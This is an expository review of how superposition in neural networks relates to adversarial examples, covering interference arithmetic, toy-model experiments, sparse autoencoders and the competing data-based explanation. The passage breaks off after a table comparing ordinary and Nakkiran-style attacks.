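# Superposition and robustness: shared feature directions, attacks that transfer between models, and suppressed behaviours that persist

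## Background: features, shared directions and adversarial examples

Superposition means that a neural network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is in French", and a layer appears to represent each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activity. When features outnumber dimensions, some directions have to overlap, so a feature that is present produces a faint false signal for features that are absent. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that show these effects and reported early evidence that superposition makes a network easier to fool.

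That evidence raised the question of how far the overlap can explain three observations. Small changes to an input make networks err. An input built to fool one network often fools another that was trained separately. And a behaviour that developers have trained out of a model can return, which suggests that training only suppressed it (the model still represents the behaviour, but it no longer reaches the output) and did not remove it (so that nobody could recover it from the model). Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main reason for the errors caused by small input changes. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause these errors, and they list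 older explanations based on the training data, the shape of the decision boundary or the nature of high-dimensional spaces.

### Activations and feature directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. A list of *d* activations is a vector in a *d*-dimensional space. For example, *d* is 512 in the last layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and 4,096 in the language model Llama 3 8B. In many layers, each number in the list is the activation of one neuron, so each neuron corresponds to one axis of the space.

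Most work on superposition assumes that a layer's activation vector *h* is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, and $a_i(x)$ is the feature's strength in the input *x*, or zero if the feature is absent. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. A network may use many nonlinear operations to detect whether a text is in French, but it then represents the result linearly, by adding a multiple of the "French" direction to the activation vector. If two inputs differ only in feature *i*, by an amount *k*, their activation vectors should differ by about $k v_i$.

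There is decent evidence for this picture. Elhage and colleagues point to word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Stevinson and colleagues note that researchers have found directions for languages, board positions and places, and that pushing the activations along such a direction changes the output. But there are exceptions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes language models that lay out the days of the week and the months in a circle, which takes two dimensions rather than one.

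The formula makes the definition of a feature look more settled than it is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and favoured a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Toy models avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the features in advance.

### What counts as superposition

The inner product of two directions of length 1 measures their overlap. It is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Stevinson and colleagues define superposition by two conditions:

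1. **Interference.** The features outnumber the dimensions, and at least two feature directions have an inner product other than zero.
2. **Recoverability.** Some function, the decoder, takes the activation vector and returns approximately the right value for every feature.

Without the recoverability condition, any set of directions would qualify, even one from which no later layer could get anything useful. Whether a code meets the condition depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues give the smallest possible example, in which two features share a single dimension and are stored in opposite directions, so that $h = a_1 - a_2$. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, independently of the other. The best linear decoder explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A decoder that assigns positive values of $h$ to feature 1 and negative values to feature 2 makes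 errors only when both features are present.

Large networks easily meet the numerical part of the definition. ResNet-18 uses 512 numbers to sort images into 1,000 classes, and Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 to choose among more than 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is the norm in widely used architectures, but the counts alone don't fully establish this. Shi and colleagues note that having more directions than dimensions guarantees that at least two directions overlap, but not that a decoder can recover the values.

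To induce superposition, experimenters insert a bottleneck, a layer so narrow that features must share dimensions. They measure the result in features per dimension, the number of represented features divided by the layer's width. The feature geometry, or Gram matrix, is the full table of inner products between feature directions. Rotating all the directions together does not change it, which matters because superposition is easy to confuse with something that rotation does change.

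A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties. If two features lie on perpendicular axes, one per neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating back restores the original code exactly. Superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, but Shi and colleagues also report that they develop in networks with more than enough neurons for every feature, because the random starting weights happened to put two features on one neuron. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition.

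### The readout of one feature

To read feature *j*, take the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. Substituting the weighted sum for *h* gives

$$v_j \cdot h \;=\; v_j \cdot \sum_i a_i v_i \;=\; a_j \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term on the right is the feature's own value, since a direction of length 1 has an inner product of 1 with itself. The sum is the interference, to which every other active feature contributes its strength multiplied by its overlap with feature *j*. A positive overlap makes feature *j* look stronger than it is, and a negative one makes it look weaker.

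Each term of the sum is a product, so a large overlap between two features does no harm if they never occur together. Many small overlaps can add up if their features are active at the same time. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) states formally that the feature geometry determines which interactions are possible and whether they help or hurt, and that the features' activity on real data determines whether those interactions happen and how strong they are.

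### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found that a two-dimensional network with five equally important and rarely active features arranges their directions as a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. That is 2.5 features per dimension. Each direction overlaps its two neighbours by cos 72° = 0.309 and the other two by cos 144° = −0.809.

To reduce errors in the readout, the network adds a constant, the bias, and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. In this example, the bias is −0.309. The table shows the results when one feature is active (at 0°) and when two are active (at 0° and 144°). Each active feature has the value 1.

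| Feature at | One active: raw readout | After bias and ReLU | Two active: raw readout | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.309 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, all four absent features come out as exactly zero, because the bias cancels the false signal of 0.309 in the two neighbours and the ReLU sets the negative readouts of the other two to zero. The bias also shrinks the active feature from 1 to 0.691. A fixed rescaling can undo this, and the trained networks partly compensate by lengthening their feature vectors.

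When the features at 0° and 144° are both active, the network misses both and instead outputs the inactive feature at 72°. That feature lies between the two active ones and receives 0.309 from each, which leaves a false 0.309 after the bias. The two active features nearly cancel each other, and both come out as zero. A better decoder would not help, because the directions at 0° and 144° add up to 0.618 times the direction at 72°. The activation vector is therefore identical to the one the 72° feature would produce alone at strength 0.618.

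A different arrangement would not remove the overlap either. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of any set of unit directions, counting each pair in both orders. For five directions in a plane the bound is 7.5, and the pentagon meets it exactly. A space of several thousand dimensions can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the individual overlaps can be far smaller than 0.309, although each feature then overlaps with many more others.

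### Why sparse inputs make sharing cheap

Sparse features are absent from most inputs. For example, most sentences do not mention Martin Luther King, and most patches of a photograph contain no dog's ear. If each of the five pentagon features is present independently 5% of the time, about 77% of inputs contain none of them and about 20% contain exactly one, the case that the bias and the ReLU handle. Only 2.3% of inputs contain two or more. That share rises to 81% if each feature is present half the time, which makes the pentagon useless.

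The two-feature code of Shi and colleagues gives a formula for the tradeoff. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*. A network that stores one feature and always answers "absent" for the other has an expected squared error of *p*. A network that stores both in opposite directions has an expected squared error of $2p^2$, because it fails only when both features are present, and then gets both wrong. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half. When *p* is 5%, the error is 0.005 instead of 0.05.

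Networks do learn to share directions during training. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions and five features of unequal importance. When all the features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) later analysed mathematically a large layer whose features are equally important, independent and rarely active. In such a layer, storing a few more features than there are dimensions always gains more than it loses, so a network without sharing is never optimal. This result does not cover real features, which are neither independent nor equally important.

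All of this concerns average error over inputs that occur naturally, and an adversary has no reason to stick to those.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer is still the same. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers usually measure the change either by the largest change to any single input value or by the straight-line length of the whole change. A budget is meaningful only if the measure is known, because changing every pixel by one brightness level is a tiny change by the first measure but, in a large image, a considerable one by the second.

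An adversarial example must leave the correct answer unchanged, but this can be hard to verify. In the artificial task that Stevinson and colleagues built, a simple sum over the inputs determines the correct class, so they could recompute it after every attack. Nobody has such a formula for photographs, so they follow the usual practice of keeping the original label.

Most attacks use the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would increase the model's error fastest. In projected gradient descent (PGD), an attacker with access to the model's weights computes the gradient, takes a small step in that direction, reduces the total change to the allowed limit if it is too large, and repeats. Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD for 50 steps from each of five starting points. A model that is not robust may still survive a gradient attack if its gradient doesn't indicate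 which changes would increase the error. Elhage and colleagues found that on very sparse inputs most of their network's ReLUs output zero, which leaves the gradient flat, so they derived their attacks by formula instead.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated size. Transfer measures how well an attack made for one model works on another. It matters in practice because the attacker needs no access to the target model.

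The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs as well as clean ones. Gorton and Lewis minimise

$$\alpha\, L(x) + (1-\alpha)\, L(x_{\text{adv}})$$

where *L* is the model's error, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked version of the input *x*, and α sets the balance between the two. They use one half. Because the attacks must fit the model as it currently is, training has to generate new ones as it goes, which makes the method expensive.

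The readout formula links superposition to adversarial examples. Sparsity keeps interference small because natural inputs rarely activate many overlapping features together. An attacker can search for inputs that do, slightly changing many features that each overlap the target a little, until the total interference exceeds what the bias was set to offset.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they measure

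In a toy model anyone can read the feature directions off the weights. In a trained image or language model nobody knows the features, and researchers have to estimate them. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on the activations of one layer of the first. It works in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

The first step turns the activation vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, called latents, using learned weights *U*, a bias *b* and a nonlinear function σ such as the ReLU. The second step rebuilds the activation vector as a sum of learned directions, the columns of *D*, each multiplied by its latent, plus a constant *c*. Training reduces the reconstruction error and uses a penalty or a fixed limit to keep all but a few latents at zero for any one input. If the layer's activations are sparse sums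 of feature directions, the columns of *D* should resemble those directions.

The experimenter chooses the number of latents in a dictionary, so counting latents does not tell us how many features there are. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the combined training objective than the best dictionary with two latents.

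The sparsity penalty can also distort latents that start out correct. Suppose one latent stands for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", and the penalty counts both activations. The autoencoder can reduce the penalty, with no loss in reconstruction, by adding the "begins with S" direction to the latent for "short" and leaving the general latent inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues found this case in an autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. They also showed that the incentive exists even when the two feature directions are perpendicular, so the distortion comes from the autoencoder and would arise even in a layer with no superposition.

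Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true feature directions. In another experiment covered by the survey, Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents. Two popular designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions reasonably closely. A third design recovered nearly all of them on the same kind of data, so the failure is not inevitable. In a real network, however, nobody knows the true directions, so nobody can check whether an autoencoder has recovered them.

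Networks trained on chess come closest to providing a known set of features to check autoencoders against, because the board position is known. Karvonen and colleagues scored autoencoders on how well single latents picked out properties of the board. The best reached 0.48, against 0.11 when the underlying network had random weights. Linear probes, which are simple readouts fitted to labelled examples of each property, reached 0.98. The autoencoders had clearly picked up something the network learned, but they missed much of the board information that the probes could read.

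## The case that shared directions make networks vulnerable

Training minimises a network's average error, while an attacker looks for the inputs that produce the largest error. Elhage and colleagues, as well as Gorton and Lewis, argue that superposition creates a gap between the average error and the largest error.

### From small overlaps to a large error

Elhage and colleagues split the training loss of their toy networks, which is an average over inputs, by the number of active features in each input. When features are rare, almost all the loss comes from inputs with one active feature or none. On those inputs, the bias and the ReLU cancel the interference, as they did in the pentagon. Interference that appears only when many features are active barely affects the loss, so training does little to prevent it.

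Correlations between features widen the gap between the interference that natural inputs cause and the interference an attacker can cause. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on two sets of features, where the members of each set always occur together. The network gave features in the same set nearly perpendicular directions, so the overlaps were mostly between features from different sets. Features that never occur together tended to get opposite directions. Natural inputs therefore cause even less interference than the overlaps alone would suggest, but an attacker can combine features in any way.

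Without superposition, the weights from the inputs of such a network to its first output are 1 for the matching feature and 0 for every other feature. With superposition, the zeros become small positive and negative numbers, which are the overlaps. To raise the first output, the attacker slightly raises every input with a positive overlap and slightly lowers every input with a negative one. All the contributions then have the same sign, and their sum can exceed the bias.

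Gorton and Lewis add that the damage can grow with depth. False features in one layer feed into the next, where they can interfere with more features, and an attacker can choose a perturbation that exploits the overlaps in every layer at once. This argument is plausible, but they can't test it with their toy networks, which have only one hidden layer.

More training data would not solve the problem. Elhage and colleagues point out that even with unlimited sparse data, the best possible network would still use superposition, so it would still be open to this attack.

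### How large the effect can be

The readout formula gives an upper limit on what such an attack can do to one layer. The calculation in this subsection is arithmetic, not a published measurement, and it leaves out the bias and the ReLU until the worked example. It also assumes the attacker can change each feature separately, as in the toy models, where the inputs are the features.

Suppose the attacker changes each feature *i* by an amount $\delta_i$, and the whole change has length ε. The readout of feature *j* then shifts by

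$$\sum_i \delta_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The shift is largest when each $\delta_i$ is proportional to the overlap $v_j \cdot v_i$, and it then equals

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i (v_j \cdot v_i)^2}$$

The sum includes the feature's overlap with itself, which is 1. If *N* directions of length 1 are spread evenly over *d* dimensions, the sum equals *N/d*, the number of features per dimension. "Evenly" here means that the directions form what Shi and colleagues call a unit-norm tight frame, as the pentagon's do. One readout can therefore shift by up to ε times the square root of the number of features per dimension. The same perturbation also moves the other readouts. The full list of changes is the perturbation multiplied by *N/d*, so the output as a whole can shift by up to ε times the number of features per dimension.

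For the pentagon, with 2.5 features per dimension, the limits are 1.58ε for one readout and 2.5ε for the whole output. In a network without superposition, both limits are ε.

The table shows this attack on the pentagon network, with the network's bias of −0.309 included. The feature at 72° is active with value 1, and the attacker wants the network to output the absent feature at 0°. The perturbation has length 0.1, a tenth of the input's length.

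| Feature at | Change to the input | Readout before | Readout after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +0.063 | 0.309 | 0.467 | 0 | 0.158 |
| 72° | +0.020 | 1.000 | 1.049 | 0.691 | 0.740 |
| 144° | −0.051 | 0.309 | 0.181 | 0 | 0 |
| 216° | −0.051 | −0.809 | −0.937 | 0 | 0 |
| 288° | +0.020 | −0.809 | −0.760 | 0 | 0 |

The active neighbour already cancels the bias, so the entire shift of 0.158 appears in the output. Only 0.063 of the shift comes from the change to the target feature itself, and the rest comes from interference. On an empty input, the same attack would have no effect, because 0.158 is well below the 0.309 that the bias subtracts.

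The attack also pushes two absent features, those at 144° and 216°, below zero, although features are never negative in the toy models' training data. An attacker who could only raise features would be much weaker here, shifting the readout at 0° by at most 1.09ε.

In a wide layer, tiny individual overlaps can add up. For example, 40,960 features spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions have a typical overlap of only about 0.015, yet together they allow a shift of 3.16ε in one readout. Gorton and Lewis write that the attacker can make the total interference arbitrarily large, subject to the perturbation budget. But if the budget limits the length of the change to the features, the maximum shift grows only with the square root of the number of features per dimension, so a hundredfold shift in one readout would take 10,000 features per dimension. If superposition in a real network turns a tiny perturbation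 into a very large error, much of the increase probably has to come from successive layers amplifying the error. Three layers that each multiplied the error by 2.5 would increase it almost sixteenfold, provided that the error leaving each layer pointed in the next layer's most sensitive direction and no bias or ReLU removed any of it.

### The 2022 experiment

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on toy networks trained with increasingly sparse features. They limited the perturbation's length to a tenth of the average input length. For each feature, they computed the perturbation proportional to that feature's overlaps, as in the table, then used the one that did the most damage.

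They compared each network with one that had no superposition, because the task is to reproduce the input. Changing the input by ε changes the right answer by ε too, so even a perfect network's output would move by that much. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold, closely following the number of features per dimension. This is about the increase one would expect from the arithmetic for a layer with a few features per dimension.

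They also briefly tried the reverse, using adversarial training to reduce superposition. This worked, but to eliminate superposition completely they had to raise the attacks to 80% of the input's length, which is no longer a small perturbation.

### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis extended both halves of this work. They trained 30 toy networks, each with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. Sparsity ranged from every feature being present in every input to each being present in 10% of inputs. Their main attack adds a little noise to move off the point where the loss is flat, then takes one step along the gradient to maximise the total error. The 2022 attack targets one output at a time.

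As features became rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis repeated the 2022-style attack and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability.

Their printed formula for features per dimension needs a small correction. It divides the sum of the squared lengths of all feature vectors by *n*, their symbol for the number of features in these experiments. With 100 features of length about 1, the result could hardly exceed 1, yet they treat values above 1 as the sign of superposition. Elhage and colleagues divide by the number of dimensions instead, which here gives a maximum of about 5. The slip probably comes from the background section of the 2025 paper, where *n* stands for the number of dimensions. It doesn't affect the correlation, because it only changes the constant that divides every value.

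The correlation of 0.99 is not independent evidence that counting features predicts vulnerability. If we ignore the bias and the ReLU, the sum of squared lengths divided by the number of dimensions is also the average factor by which the network stretches a perturbation that reaches the hidden layer. A network that scores higher on this measure must therefore be more sensitive on average, whatever made its weights large. The experiment does show that the relationship still holds with the bias and the ReLU included, which was not guaranteed.

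Under the gradient attack, vulnerability dipped at the level of sparsity where the features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis did not expect this dip and do not explain it. The sensitivity formula does not predict it either, because the formula depends only on the number of features per dimension.

The ReLU may be part of the reason. In an antipodal pair, at most one of the two readouts can be positive, so the ReLU blocks the other. This reduces the largest possible shift in the whole output from 2ε to 1.41ε, which is also the largest shift possible on a single readout. In the pentagon, the attacker can push two neighbouring outputs up at once and shift the whole output by about 1.81ε. An attack that maximises total error would therefore gain less from antipodal pairs than from other arrangements, while an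 attack on a single output would be unaffected. This is only a conjecture from the arithmetic, but it would fit with a dip that stands out under the gradient attack. In any case, two networks with the same number of features per dimension need not be equally vulnerable.

Another drawback of varying sparsity is that it changes the test inputs along with the network. Gorton and Lewis think this makes them underestimate the effect. With fewer active features, fewer ReLUs are open, so an attack should have fewer ways to change the output.

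To change the network while keeping the sparsity of the data fixed, the researchers used adversarial training on a second set of networks over the same range of sparsity. These networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks compared in detail, the mean interference between different features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. Attacked inputs activated many interfering features in the ordinary network, but looked much like clean inputs in the adversarially trained one.

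They offer an intuition for this result and say explicitly that it isn't a derivation. Let $I$ be the interference that an input causes in a network with parameters θ. Ordinary training then roughly solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,I(x;\theta)\,]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of natural inputs. Adversarial training instead resembles

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\mathcal{D}'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}'}\,[\,I(x;\theta)\,]$$

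where $\mathcal{D}'$ ranges over unusual distributions that an attacker could produce. Overlaps that cost almost nothing under the first objective can be expensive under the second.

Together, these experiments make a good case that superposition causes vulnerability in toy models. More superposition comes with more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduces both. But it is less clear what adversarial training changed. The measure counts features correctly only if every represented feature's vector has a length of about 1. If all the vectors became 30% shorter but the angles between them stayed the same, the measured features per dimension and the mean interference would both fall by about half. Gorton and Lewis report that the robust networks had strikingly similar geometries to the ordinary ones, which is compatible with some such shrinking. The robust networks were also often more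 robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the amount of superposition can't be the only thing that affects robustness.

### What superposition could explain

Elhage and colleagues sketched a "superposition maximalist stance" without adopting it. Gorton and Lewis developed it into a list of six phenomena that superposition could explain. These include the existence of adversarial examples, their transfer between models, and the ability of networks to learn correct behaviour from mislabelled adversarial examples.

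Superposition could explain why adversarial perturbations of images usually look like noise. On this account, a perturbation that makes a network classify an image as a dog adds a little of many features that are unrelated to dogs but whose directions overlap with the "dog" direction. A mixture of hundreds of unrelated patterns would probably look like noise, whereas added dog features should look at least slightly like a dog. The finding that networks put overlaps between features that rarely occur together also supports this explanation, because the mixed patterns then don't belong together in any natural image.

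Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually makes a network less accurate on clean inputs. Superposition offers a natural explanation for the lost accuracy, since a network that reduces the overlap between its features can represent fewer of them. It explains much less of the extra computation, which is needed largely to generate new attacks throughout training.

Adversarially trained image classifiers also tend to be easier to interpret, with neurons that correspond to concepts people recognise. Gorton and Lewis reason that a network with less superposition can use a neuron for a single feature, and that its neurons are less noisy. However, less superposition doesn't guarantee such neurons, because even perpendicular feature directions can each be spread over many neurons. Something else must align the features with the neurons.

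The hypothesis gains support because one mechanism could explain all six phenomena. But researchers had observed all six before anyone connected them to superposition, and fitting known facts is an easier test than predicting new ones. Gorton and Lewis did derive a new prediction about the activations of robust ResNet18 classifiers, and their measurements matched it, though they measured superposition only indirectly.

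### The price of robustness

The most important consequence would be a limit on how robust a network of a given size can be. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition lets a network imitate a much larger, sparsely active one. If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a robust network has to give up some of this advantage, a tradeoff they call fundamental and unavoidable. Stevinson and colleagues likewise trace the vulnerability they study to efficient encoding, which makes it a side effect of a useful property.

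For simple readouts, one can make the tradeoff exact. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. For directions of length 1, the definition reduces to

$$D_j = \frac{1}{\sum_i (v_j \cdot v_i)^2}$$

A feature with its own dimension has a dimensionality of 1. In an antipodal pair each feature has 1/2, and in the pentagon each has 2/5. The sum in the denominator is the same one that appeared in the sensitivity calculation, so an attack of length ε can shift the readout of feature *j* by up to

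$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{D_j}}$$

Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Scherlis and colleagues that these fractions can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. Making a readout more robust uses more of this limited total, since halving its largest possible shift requires four times as large a share of a dimension. If a layer with 512 dimensions must keep every readout's shift to 1.58ε or less, it can hold at most 1,280 features. If it must allow no amplification, the limit is 512. These figures are again arithmetic, for directions of length 1 and before the bias and the ReLU. Training a separate linear readout does not help when the directions are evenly spread, because it can reduce the shift only by reducing the true signal in the same proportion.

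"Unavoidable" is still too strong, because the result depends on the decoder and the attack. Gorton and Lewis support their argument with compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. They say this theory guarantees recovery only under random conditions, not adversarial ones. Shi and colleagues describe a stronger guarantee. If the directions are suitable, a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input exactly recovers every combination of *k* active features, including the worst one an attacker could choose. The number of dimensions it needs grows only in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$, so there can be far more features than dimensions.

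This guarantee does not cover the attack described above, because the attack changes nearly every feature slightly, so the input no longer has only *k* active features. An ordinary network layer also applies only a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, rather than solving an optimisation problem. The tradeoff therefore applies to simple readouts that face diffuse attacks. Attacks on real networks might well be of this kind, but the mathematics cannot establish that, because a real attacker changes pixels or words and does not directly control each feature.

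Some evidence also suggests that networks do not always have to give up features to become more robust. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska and colleagues estimated the effective number of features from the activity of sparse autoencoders and found that adversarial training can increase this number while improving robustness. According to Shi and colleagues, the count rose on simple tasks when the network had ample capacity, and fell on complex tasks or in networks with little capacity. A network with spare capacity might therefore become more robust without representing less. This evidence is not decisive, because the count depends on how well the autoencoders recover the features, but it makes a universal trade-off between features and robustness unlikely.

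The researchers who link superposition to adversarial examples are cautious about how much it explains. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much it contributes in practice, and noted compelling theories that do not involve it. Gorton and Lewis call superposition a major factor, but accept that adversarial examples could have several causes. They also stress that nobody has a method for changing superposition directly in a real model, so they cannot estimate how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from it.

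## The case for other causes: data, decision boundaries and training

The best-known alternative to superposition as the cause of adversarial vulnerability is the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the correct label, and that a small change to the pixels can reverse these patterns. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them. This view is still current among researchers who work on defences. *Ignition Phase* (2025) gives it as the primary explanation for vulnerability, rather than errors in how networks encode their inputs.

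### Useful patterns that are easy to change

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" more broadly than the superposition literature does. For them, a feature is any function *f* that turns an input into a number, whether or not a network represents it. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

and robust if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

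$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

An invented example shows how vulnerable such features can make a classifier. Suppose each input consists of two independent, normally distributed measurements. The first averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first measurement alone identifies the class 84% of the time and the second 98% of the time, so the best classifier uses both but relies heavily on the second, and gets 98.7% right. An attacker who can change the second measurement by 0.2 cuts that classifier's accuracy to 9%. A classifier that used only the first measurement would still get 79% right if the attacker changed that measurement by 0.2.

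This example has two features in two dimensions, so they don't need to share a direction. A network can therefore be easy to fool without any superposition, because its most informative evidence is also the easiest to change. Whether this happens with real photographs has to be tested.

### Training on attacked, mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues started with a standard ResNet-50 classifier and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a target class for each training image, changed the image slightly until the classifier chose that class, and then relabelled the image with it. To a person, the resulting images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

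| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, target fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row, the fixed version, is the most convincing. Every attacked cat is labelled "deer", every attacked deer is labelled "dog", and so on. A network that learned from the visible content would label clean cats as deer and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, it must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps it recognise clean images. Goh showed in 2019 that faint visible cues in the perturbations could account for a little of the accuracy in the random version, but in the fixed version the visible content points to the wrong label.

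The researchers also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They adjusted the pixels of a random photograph until it produced almost the same last-layer activations in an adversarially trained network as a chosen training image did, then gave it that image's label. Ordinary training on these filtered CIFAR-10 images produced a network with 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% accuracy under attacks of length 0.5, compared with 95.3% and 0% for the same training on the original images. Adversarial training reached 70.9% under the same attacks, so filtering the data recovered less than a third of that robustness.

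If the patterns are in the data, as this account holds, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, and an attack that changes those patterns should transfer between the networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the images they had altered to fool ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from those images were also the kinds that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by attacks made with ResNet-50. This fits the account, but five is a small sample, and a network that resembles ResNet-50 in some other way might both learn more from the images and be fooled more often.

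Later work has narrowed the claim that these patterns are simply part of the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them with self-supervised learning, in which a network trains without labels, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. They compared the accuracy from filtered CIFAR-10 images with that from natural ones under four training methods, three of them self-supervised. In the worst case, images with robust features kept 79% of the natural accuracy, while images with non-robust features kept 31%. Attacks made for a network trained by one method also rarely fooled networks trained by another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method.

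This means the data cannot be the whole explanation, because the training method affects which patterns a network uses. But it doesn't refute the 2019 experiment, which only showed that the patterns help to predict labels. Also, the non-robust images came from a network trained with labels, so they were likely to suit that kind of training best.

Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the "robust" images had little robustness against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Part of the difference from the original results may come from how the two experiments measured the size of an attack. Li and colleagues limited the largest change to any pixel, whereas the original experiment limited the length of the whole change.

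### The reply from superposition

Gorton and Lewis respond to the experiment with mislabelled images by suggesting that the attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". A circuit is a group of connected features that performs part of a computation.

The pentagon network shows how this could work. Activating its features at 0° and 144° together produces the same activation vector as activating the feature at 72° at lower strength. If the feature at 72° is "dog", an attacker can make the network output "dog" by activating the other two. A second network with the same arrangement of features, trained to output "dog" for this pair, learns the correct output for that activation vector. It will therefore also classify clean dog inputs correctly, even though the attack contained nothing dog-like.

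The explanation fails if the second network arranges its features differently, because learning that the features at 0° and 144° mean "dog" would then teach it nothing about the feature at 72°. Ilyas and colleagues had considered a similar explanation of their attacks. Under their definitions, a reliable feature mixed with a useless but easily changed pattern also counts as useful and non-robust, and an attacker would change the useless part. They rejected this explanation because a network trained on useless patterns would not recognise clean images. That objection is good only if the two networks don't share the interference.

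So the two accounts do predict different things, at least in a toy task where every feature is robust and independent of the others, so that an attack on a compressed network could exploit only interference. If someone relabelled the attacked inputs and trained a new network on them, the data account would give no reason to expect the new network to do well on clean inputs. The superposition account would predict that it does well if the two networks share a feature geometry and poorly if they don't. Gorton and Lewis did not run this test. Their reply fits a result that was already six years old, and only with the added assumption of shared geometry.

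### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Some adversarial examples do not contain useful patterns for the target class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built them by training ten extra networks on the same task and searching for perturbations that fooled only the original one. The search minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where *L* is a network's error on the image *x* for a given label. The first term pushes the original network *f* towards the wrong class *t*. The second keeps the ten other networks $f_i$ on the correct class *y*. The table compares these attacks with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, for perturbations of length up to 2.5.

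| Result | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the original network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Clean accuracy after training on attacked, relabelled images | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels on clean images | 27.3% | 70.8% |

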